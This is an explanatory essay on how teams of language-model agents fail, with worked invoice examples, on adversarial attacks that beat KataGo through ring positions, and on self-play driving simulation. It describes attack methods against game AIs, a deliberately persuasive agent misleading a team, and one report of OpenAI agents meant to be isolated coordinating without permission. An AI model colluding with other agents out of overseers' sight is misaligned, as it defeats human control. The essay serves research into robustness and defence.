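In ALEM and the mazes, partners gain by helping each other. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which partners' interests partly conflicted, as in haggling over a price or organising workers to act together. Designers built agents without knowing the final situations or partners. In some rounds, copies of an agent made up most of the group and had to keep cooperating when a few others behaved differently. In other rounds, the agent was a newcomer and had to recognise and follow the group's habits. The agents had moderate success in negotiation but did badly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. ALEM agents mostly use messages to tell willing teammates where to stand and when to act, so a good score there doesn't show that an agent can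 persuade a reluctant partner. The contest did not test how well models from different makers work together, because designers supplied only the code around a language model.

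## Teams of language-model agents on software and office tasks

In ALEM, three agents had to decide among themselves who would do what. When companies use teams of agents for programming or paperwork, they often assign the roles in advance and include an agent that only checks the others' work. Such a team might catch a rare mistake that a single agent would miss, or it might pass the mistake along until nobody can tell where it came from. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the checker can compare the work with anything besides its teammates' writing.

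### One odd invoice

Suppose a company uses a team of five agents to pay its suppliers. A planner divides the work, three workers read the invoices, and a checker approves the payments. Today's 300 invoices include one from a new German supplier for "1.250 EUR". In Germany the point separates thousands, so the invoice is for one thousand two hundred and fifty euros.

1. The planner gives each worker 100 invoices and asks for a table of suppliers and amounts. It doesn't mention number formats, because every earlier supplier used the English one.
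2. A worker reads the German amount as one euro and 25 cents and enters 1.25 in its table.
3. The planner merges the three tables and calculates the total.
4. The checker confirms that the rows add up to the total and that no supplier appears twice. It approves the payments, and the supplier receives €1.25.

The worker made the error and the planner passed it on. The error was hard to see in the table because the only clue was the three digits after the point on the invoice, and the worker had dropped the last one. The checker's sums were correct, but it had nothing to compare the amount with. It might have caught the error by opening the invoice, although a checker running the same model as the worker could easily misread the figure in the same way. Comparing the amount with the company's purchase order, which lists €1,250, would be a better test.

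Even a worker that noticed something odd might not have prevented the mistake. If it had added the note "amount looks low" and the planner's merged table had no column for notes, the warning would have been lost. A single agent doing the whole job would at least have had the original invoice in its record when it made the payment.

### The Berkeley failure taxonomy

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. A trace is the full record of a run, including the agents' messages and actions. Six human experts took part in the analysis, which produced MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The table shows these groups, with the shares of individual kinds that Meiklejohn (2026) lists in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems,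 Part 4*.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

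In the invoice example, the checker's approval would count as an incomplete check.

Cemri and colleagues measured how well labellers agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human experts reached 0.88. A language model that labelled traces automatically reached 0.77 against the experts, which is good. Its raw accuracy was higher, at 94%, because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces and even careless labellers would often agree. If the 0.77 and the 94% describe the same labels, chance alone would give about 74% agreement.

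The 32% share for misalignment between agents overstates how many failures come from teamwork, because it includes problems an agent can have when working alone, such as acting against its own reasoning or drifting off the task. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input are the only kinds in this group that clearly require a second agent, and together they make up less than 3% of failures. The true share is between these two figures because, for example, some agents that failed to ask for clarification should have asked a teammate.

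*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, February 2026) provides more evidence of this overlap. It applies MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, a test in which agents diagnose faults in computer systems. Each trace came from a single agent, yet failures that MAST classes as inter-agent were common. For example, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 acted against its own reasoning in 92% of its failed runs.

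The three models tested failed in different ways. On average, Google's Gemini 3 Flash found 75.5% of what it should have found, and its failed runs averaged 2.6 kinds of failure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B found only 12.4% and averaged 5.3 kinds per failed run, because an early error often led to others. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of earlier parts of its own record in 24% of runs, while Gemini never did.

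Gemini's main weakness was declaring a problem solved without proper evidence. Incorrect checks were 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent should not be able to finish until a tool confirms the result, for instance by showing that an alert has cleared. For the invoice team, the purchase order would provide that confirmation. However, the post lists incorrect checks both as fatal failures and as failures an agent can recover from, so the comparison doesn't show how often a bad check causes a run to fail.

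MAST is a guide to common failures. A failure that occurs in one run in 10,000 has about an 85% chance of never appearing in MAST's 1,642 traces. The taxonomy also comes from teams that share a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some failures arise only when agents have separate owners and private information, and some MAST failures, such as a reset of the shared conversation, disappear in that setting.

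### Which tasks gain from a team

The broadest comparison of teams with single agents is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). It covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Besides a single agent, the study tested four structures:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
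- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. The invoice team comes closest to this.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents message each other directly.

Every structure had the same total budget for reasoning, so the messages a team exchanged left its agents less room to think. The table shows the single agent's average success rate on five of the six task sets and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst team structures.

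| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

In the sixth set, which covered command-line work, independent teams gained 2% and centralised teams lost 19%. The average change across all tasks and structures was −0.3%.

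Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. When crafting an object, however, each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

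Teams also added little when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which is the study's most robust result. Many of its other statistical patterns weaken once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. The software and command-line sets contained only 20 tasks each, so any one model's small losses there could be due to chance.

The study also contains some of the best evidence that teams catch errors. Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents reviewed the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Centralised teams left out needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Independent teams, which had no review, made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent. However, reviewing requires messages between agents, which can also go wrong. Coordination failures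 occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

The study reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These numbers are easy to misread. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused in the traces, not how many more tasks the teams failed. For failed tasks, the relevant ratio is

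(1 − team success rate) / (1 − single-agent success rate).

In the study, independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio of the team failure rate to the single-agent failure rate is 0.630 / 0.534, or about 1.18. Centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.01. Their ratio differed greatly between tasks, at 0.57 in financial analysis and 1.66 in crafting.

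None of these figures measures performance on rare inputs separately. A team that reviews its work may catch ordinary arithmetic mistakes but still mishandle a rare input, for example by paying the German supplier €1.25.

### Work that has to fit together

Two agents can each do their own part well and still produce a combined result that doesn't work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests this with 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Two agents each add a different feature to their own copy of the same code, and they can message each other at any time. For example, one agent might make images editable while the other adds backups to the same part of the program. The benchmark then automatically merges their changes and tests both features. The researchers checked that the features were compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks their own reference solutions conflicted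 when merged, so the agents usually needed to coordinate.

When each agent in a pair built one of two features, pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both. Across all five models tested, pairs did 30% worse on average. Part of the gap may come from dividing the information, since the single agent read both feature descriptions and each member of a pair read only its own. The need to get two features right can't explain the gap, because the single agent had to do that too.

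Messages between agents reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Two sets of changes can merge cleanly and still break a feature. Agents left direct questions unanswered, sent warnings too late and broke promises about which lines they would change. They also made claims about the code that their partners couldn't verify from their own copies.

Performance fell far more for these pairs than for the teams that fixed software issues in the agent-scaling study, where it fell by between 2% and 15%. The tests differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that each CooperBench agent had its own goal to protect and neither saw the whole task. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

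*Silo-Bench* (2026) gives each agent only part of the data and asks the team for an answer that depends on all of it, as if three workers each had a third of the invoices and together had to find the supplier with the largest total. It tested 30 such tasks in 54 configurations, for a total of 1,620 experiments. The agents shared plenty of information and chose sensible patterns for exchanging it, but they often failed to combine it into a correct answer. On complex tasks, coordination cancelled out all the time saved by working in parallel. Teams did worse on these tasks when one agent took the lead without being told to, because everything had to pass through that agent.

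Meiklejohn concludes that teams cannot be relied on to integrate information and that most tasks require it, but the second claim goes too far. In the agent-scaling study, orchestrators combined the findings of several agents well enough to raise success in financial analysis by 81%. Those agents had access to the same sources, though, and each had a meaningful piece of the analysis to report. The Silo-Bench result matters more when the decisive fact is a detail that only one agent has.

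*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two forecasting questions on which teams of agents went wrong. On one, a minority of the agents had the right view but abandoned it when the others criticized it. On the other, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These two cases show how a team can dismiss or overlook a warning, but not how often this happens.

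### Voting and shared errors

A company might try to protect itself by adding more checkers and following the majority. Suppose three checkers are each wrong about 10% of payments. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are. If their errors are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. This is a large improvement on one checker.

Now suppose that half of each checker's errors have a common cause that misleads all three, such as an ambiguous number format. This happens in 5% of cases. In the remaining 95%, each checker is wrong independently with probability 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. The majority is then wrong with probability

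0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8%. If the checkers share all their errors, the figure is 10% and the second and third checkers add nothing. More voters don't solve the problem. With five checkers, the error rate falls to 0.9% if they are independent but only to 5.1% if half their errors are shared, and no number of checkers can bring it below 5%.

Majority voting can make rare errors more likely even while it improves the average. Suppose 1% of invoices have an unusual format that each checker misreads 60% of the time, and each checker misreads 5% of the others. Even if all errors are independent within each type of invoice, a majority vote will be wrong more often than a single checker on the unusual invoices, though less often on the rest.

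| | One checker | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 5% | 0.7% |
| Unusual invoices | 60% | 65% |
| All invoices | 5.6% | 1.4% |

The overall error rate falls by three quarters, so the company would probably regard the vote as a success. But when each checker is wrong more than half the time on some type of input, the majority tends to be wrong too. With 15 checkers, the majority would misread 79% of the unusual invoices.

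In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues tested voting among up to 15 agents on maths questions with typing errors or stray punctuation, using six fairly small open models. Larger groups solved more problems, but they still did worse on the altered questions than on the clean ones. Altered questions are a better stand-in for unusual inputs than a standard benchmark is, but the researchers chose the alterations, which may not resemble the unusual inputs that agents encounter in office work.

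How much a vote helps therefore depends on how often models make the same mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls correlated failure among agents built on similar models "monoculture collapse". The San Francisco blackout is a comparable case outside office work. The paper lists this risk separately from conformity bias, in which agents talk one another into an error. Having the checkers vote before they see each other's answers would reduce conformity bias but not correlated failures from using similar models.

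A company can measure the overlap on old invoices whose correct amounts it knows. Two independent checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong on 1% of invoices. If half of each one's errors are shared, both will be wrong on about 5.3%, which corresponds to a correlation of

(0.053 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47.

A sample of 1,000 invoices would show the difference clearly, with about 53 joint errors instead of 10. If only two of the invoices were German, the company would learn little about German invoices, so it would also need to collect or write unusual examples for the test.

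Using models from different makers is one way to reduce shared errors, but it can also make teams perform worse. ALEM's mixed teams coordinated worse than teams of copies of one model. The agent-scaling study tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralised ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. Checkers that vote separately need less coordination than either kind of team, so these results don't rule out a benefit from mixing models there.

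Designers also can't assume that agents will stay independent just because they were set up separately. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated without permission the month before.

### Deliberate faults and blind trust

MAST, the agent-scaling study, CooperBench and Silo-Bench mostly measure failures common enough to appear in ordinary runs. To study rarer ones, researchers can use fault injection, which means introducing a fault on purpose and recording what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a working system. Fault injection shows how a team copes with a fault, but not how often such faults occur on their own.

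*MAS-FIRE*, a February 2026 study that Meiklejohn summarises, introduced 15 types of fault into three team designs. In one type, called blind trust, an agent's instructions tell it to accept whatever another agent says. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness against this fault, while the generally weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%.

Meiklejohn's explanation is that GPT-5 follows instructions more strictly, including bad ones. Suppose someone has told the invoice checker to accept every amount that a worker marks as verified, and a worker marks the €1.25. A checker that follows that instruction exactly approves the payment, even if its model could easily have recognised the German format. A less obedient checker might open the invoice anyway and find the mistake, but its disobedience would cause problems when the instruction was sensible.

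The agents trusted a teammate because their instructions required it, so the test measures only how well a model resists a badly written role. A company can avoid that fault by writing a better role. The result is still a useful warning, because designers often write roles with typical inputs in mind, as the planner did when it ignored number formats.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. Its agents learned from past answers which of their peers was reliable, and that peer then began giving wrong answers. In one set-up, DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. GPT-5-mini sometimes overruled the trusted peer when the peer's answer was clearly wrong. These models are different versions from those in *MAS-FIRE*, and they trusted the peer because of experience rather than an order. A buyer therefore can't assume that one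 company's models will always be cautious towards teammates.

According to Meiklejohn, *MAS-FIRE* also found that teams working in a straight line, with each agent handing its output to the next, were extremely vulnerable to faults. Teams designed to go back over earlier work were much more resilient, scoring 79% to 91%. The invoice team works in a straight line, and no agent returns to the original document after step 2.

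*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) further supports the view that teams can keep errors from spreading. It found that teams of language-model agents tolerated Byzantine faults, in which some members send false or inconsistent messages, better than teams of traditional agents did. It also proposes giving more weight to agents with higher estimated confidence. This should help when the mistaken agent is also unsure, but the worker that misread the German invoice would have had no reason to doubt its reading.

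Teams have a harder time with an agent that argues convincingly for wrong answers. In *When Collaboration Fails*, such an agent lowered the team's accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably help. Letting agents look up documents could make things worse, because the references made weak arguments seem more credible. The experiment used a deliberate opponent, so it is closer to sabotage than to a rare accident. An honest agent that is confidently wrong could also mislead the team, but probably less, since it would not choose its arguments to deceive.

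Checking everything would prevent much of this, but it would take more work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how little agents checked one another's work. Strong trust developed only among the more capable models. After one member proved unreliable, some Claude models began to recheck the others as well, so a single weak agent could create extra work for the whole team. More checking also does not always improve results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that additional supporting software did not consistently make agents more reliable.

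A short program may be a cheaper safeguard for the invoice team than another agent. It could compare every amount with the purchase order and stop any payment that differs by more than a few per cent. It would catch the German invoice without recognising the number format, even if a worker had marked the amount as verified. If there were no purchase order, the program could hold the payment for a person to review. That works while such cases are few, but a batch of 300 invoices without purchase orders would leave the staff with the same kind of backlog that Waymo's remote assistants faced.

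## Go programs and the opponents that search for their weaknesses

The German invoice reached the payments team by chance, and years might pass before another caused the same mistake. But a dishonest supplier who discovered a number format that made the team overpay could use it on every bill. Researchers have studied this kind of opponent most closely in the board game Go. Programs that no human can beat in ordinary play have lost almost every game to an attacker that learned to steer them into one kind of position.

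### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning and a probability for each possible next move. A look-ahead search tries promising moves and replies, using the network to judge the resulting positions. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the moves the search selected and its estimated chances of winning match the results of the games.

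Self-play can leave a Go program with a weakness that its own copies never exploit, even though each side benefits from the other's mistakes. Idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice both sides share one network and so favour the same moves. If the network misjudges a kind of position that neither side steers towards, training contains almost no games that would correct it. Even when the position does arise, the opponent may overlook the winning move for the same reason that the player failed to prevent it, and the result of the game then appears to confirm the misjudgement. In Overcooked, self-play similarly left agents with conventions that unfamiliar partners did not share.

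### An attacker trained on one opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such weaknesses by training a second program to beat KataGo:

1. The attacker starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, because its task is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query that network about any position but cannot see the numbers inside it.
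3. It begins with an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions and then to versions that search more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker exploited this by luring KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo's training. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule against passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

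The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program. This one used about 14% of KataGo's training compute and found a much deeper weakness. It beat the original, unpatched program too:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

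KataGo already plays much better than the best humans at 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, it takes over an hour to choose a single move on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the overall fall from 97.3% to 72% is too large for that.

### The ring

The attacker first builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

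To find where the network goes wrong, Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. A few parts of one late layer responded very differently to the two positions, but this doesn't explain why the network makes the mistake. KataGo's developer suspected that the network had learned to judge whether a group is safe using a local method that fails for large rings.

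People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any human or machine.

In ordinary play, by contrast, even the world's top-ranked player has taken a handicap against KataGo. Shin Jin-seo beat the program by two games to one in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he received two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He had chosen that handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

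A month later the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that a person can now beat the best programs by playing like a fool, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. He also claimed that he would have beaten AlphaGo this way if he had known the trick when they played, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report. Nobody can test that now, but it is plausible because people have used the ring against at least five other strong programs, including Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt.

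### Rare by chance and rare but sought

Players had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the ring. Nobody has measured how often a dangerous ring forms in ordinary games, so the numbers here are invented.

Suppose that one ordinary game in a million reaches a certain kind of position, and that the program always loses from there. In 10,000 ordinary games, the chance of seeing such a position at least once is 1%. Testers who played three million ordinary games without a loss of this kind could conclude, by the rule of three, that the program loses this way in at most about one game in a million. That would be correct only for ordinary opponents, because an opponent who can reach the position at will wins every game.

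If a share s of opponents seek the position, the program's loss rate from it is

s + (1 − s) / 1,000,000.

If one opponent in a thousand searches for the program's weaknesses, the rate is about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than in ordinary play. How often the position came up in past games has almost no effect on this rate.

Repairs also work differently. Suppose the weakness comes in many versions. Let pᵢ be the chance that an ordinary game reaches version i, fᵢ the chance that the program then loses, and rᵢ the chance that a determined opponent can bring version i about. The loss rates are

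ordinary play: Σ pᵢfᵢ

an opponent who knows every version: max rᵢfᵢ.

If a weakness has 100 equally rare versions and the developers repair 99, it causes 99% fewer losses in ordinary play. But an opponent still wins every time if it can reach the last version at will. Against such an opponent, the repairs help only by making that version harder to find, so the amount of training a new attacker needs matters as well as its win rate.

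*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports a similar contrast in small games, where an attacker chose which actions to take away from an agent. The attacked agent's result was −2.45 without protection. Training with randomly missing actions improved it only to −1.82, and it was −2.64 with another random method.

Even without an attacker, KataGo's official networks "start to behave nonsensically" on boards more than about 30 lines wide, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. A network adapted to large boards wins nearly every game against them on such boards. Extra training works well here because large boards do not change in response to it, whereas an attacker can search for another weakness.

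### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, a network trained this way, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network when it used 4,096 visits of search per move.

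In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested whether more thorough defences would withstand attack. They wanted a program that makes no game-losing blunders a human would avoid, takes a lot of compute to attack, and can overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

Researchers attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much training on attack positions as the May 2023 network. One attacker found a trick that doesn't involve rings of stones. *Beyond the Board* (2024), by the research institute FAR.AI, explains that KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then tries to take one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would recreate an earlier board position, and the attacker uses the extra turn to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained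 with the rule against repeating positions and its network receives a list of the moves that rule forbids.

In each of nine rounds, the researchers retrained KataGo against the latest attacker and then retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training, and the rest was self-play. With a modest amount of search, the final version lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against.

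KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches 32,768 positions per move. The original attacker was not trained against this program but still beat it in 2.5% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move.

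The table shows how attackers trained against each defence performed.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
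| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

These rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The gift attacker was trained with 6% as much compute as its target. Of the attackers used against the nine-round defence, the one from the last round was trained with 26% as much compute as its target, and the separately trained one with less than 5%.

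The separately trained attacker defeats KataGo's defence with a small variation. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that it leads KataGo to build bamboo joints, two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These shapes are strong in normal games, but here they become parts of a ring. To a person, the different rings look much alike and are equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had practised against many of them without learning what they have in common.

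The transformer's failure shows that the weakness doesn't depend on convolution. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is self-play, which all the affected programs probably used in training. This is reasonable but unproven, since they didn't train a comparable program without self-play. They also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

### Defences since 2024

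Ju, Wu and colleagues got better results by combining the two kinds of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, presented at a 2025 conference. The original attacker succeeded 24% of the time against the combined network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. Each of the 720 games began from one of 24 positions that already contained a ring, so the network had to recover from serious trouble.

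However, the researchers did not retrain the attacker against the new network, so the 24% probably understates the risk. KataGo's training on attack positions had stopped the original attacker but failed against a retrained one. Both of the researchers' networks had learned from human games, so the experiment did not test the effect of self-play.

KataGo released transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often. But no one seems to have published a test of them against newly trained attackers.

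### How far the result reaches beyond Go

The attacker that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. Someone who uses KataGo to analyse normal games therefore has little reason to worry. But anyone whose agent has enemies has reason to, because an opponent can win without being the better player. Pelrine learned the attack from the game records alone, so opponents don't each have to repeat the compute-intensive search.

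Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to build a robust agent, because the rules are exact, each turn allows a limited number of moves, and the programs play far better than people. They expect more trouble in open-ended settings if defences fail in Go. This is only partly convincing, because exact rules help the attacker too. An attacker can play an enormous number of practice games against a frozen copy of the program, at no risk, and each game ends in a clear win or loss. Someone who discovers that a traffic cone stops a delivery robot gets far fewer tries, and the company can update the robot after the first incidents. Most road users also gain nothing from making a robot fail, so attackers' win rates in Go are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. They are more relevant to fraud, where people profit from making a system fail.

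Deeper search helps, as the fall from 81% to 4% in the nine-round defence shows. But the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so it may not detect the danger until it reaches the capture. The attacker from the last round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defences, so a faster way to find attacks would let developers defend against many more of them. Developers could also update a program while attackers are still learning to exploit it, or replace plain self-play with training against a population of different strategies, which might reveal the ring without a dedicated attacker.

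## Driving policies trained in simulated traffic

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a driving policy entirely in simulated traffic made up of its own copies, and it drove well even among unfamiliar simulated drivers. Such training might have been expected to leave blind spots, since KataGo probably missed the ring because it had practised only against a program that played the same way. One likely reason the policy drove well is that its copies varied in size, destination and willingness to take risks, although they all ran the same neural network.

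### The simulator and the reward

The simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. It stretches, shears and mirrors eight synthetic town maps to make 128 variants. The agents drive 1.6 billion km in less than ten days of training, which costs under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total.

Each road user starts at a random place and gets a random destination, with up to three points to pass on the way. Each is 0.8 to 7 metres long, so the same policy may control something as small as a pedestrian or as big as a large van. Top speed, acceleration and response to steering also vary.

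An agent earns 1 point for each goal it reaches. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing and harsh manoeuvres, and there are smaller rewards for keeping to the lane and moving forward. Most of the weights are random and differ between agents. The collision penalty, for example, is

w + 0.1v,

where v is the agent's speed in metres per second and w is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, a crash costs the most reckless driver 1 point and the most careful one 4. Suppose that pulling into a small gap saves time worth 0.1 points but carries a 5% risk of such a crash. The expected penalty is 0.05 points for the reckless driver, who should go, and 0.2 for the careful one, who should wait. Each agent knows its own weights but not those of others, so it has to cope with both kinds of driver.

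### How rare encounters arise without a script

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made some simulated drivers unreliable but did not script any traffic scenarios. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. If the simulator assigned both faults independently and at these maximum rates, an inattentive driver would follow a sudden braker in one of every 200 pairs of consecutive cars. A third car behind them might then have to avoid an unscripted crash. The simulator also switches off every traffic light in a fifth of its episodes, so the policies routinely train with dark signals like those in the San Francisco blackout.

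Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a smaller system modelled on Gigaflow and measured the effects of varying the vehicles' rewards. The tenth of vehicles whose rewards penalized collisions least were involved in 49% of the collisions between vehicles, although only about 19% of random pairs include at least one of them. Their presence therefore gives the other vehicles much more practice with dangerous situations.

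The distance driven matters too. An encounter that happens once in a million km will occur about 1,600 times in a full training run. Those encounters would still be scattered among a huge number of uneventful moments, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. Gigaflow therefore compares the outcome of each action with a second network's prediction. The learning algorithm skips moments where the difference is less than 1% of the recent maximum. This removes about 80% of moments and more than doubles the speed of training. In a shorter experiment, a policy trained without this filter also did much worse on one of the driving benchmarks.

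Some skills took a long time to appear. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. Cars in the farthest lane sometimes merged after 3 million km of training, and after 90 million km, every car got through in all 100 trials.

### Results on driving benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. In two, the other vehicles follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. The table gives scores out of 100, and the CARLA scores are averages over three sets of routes.

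| Benchmark | Other vehicles | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Follow hand-written rules | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Follow IDM along the lane | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Follow IDM along recorded human paths | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The policy was not trained on the Waymax or nuPlan maps. The CARLA result is a weaker test of driving on unfamiliar roads, because Gigaflow's training maps are variants of CARLA's maps.

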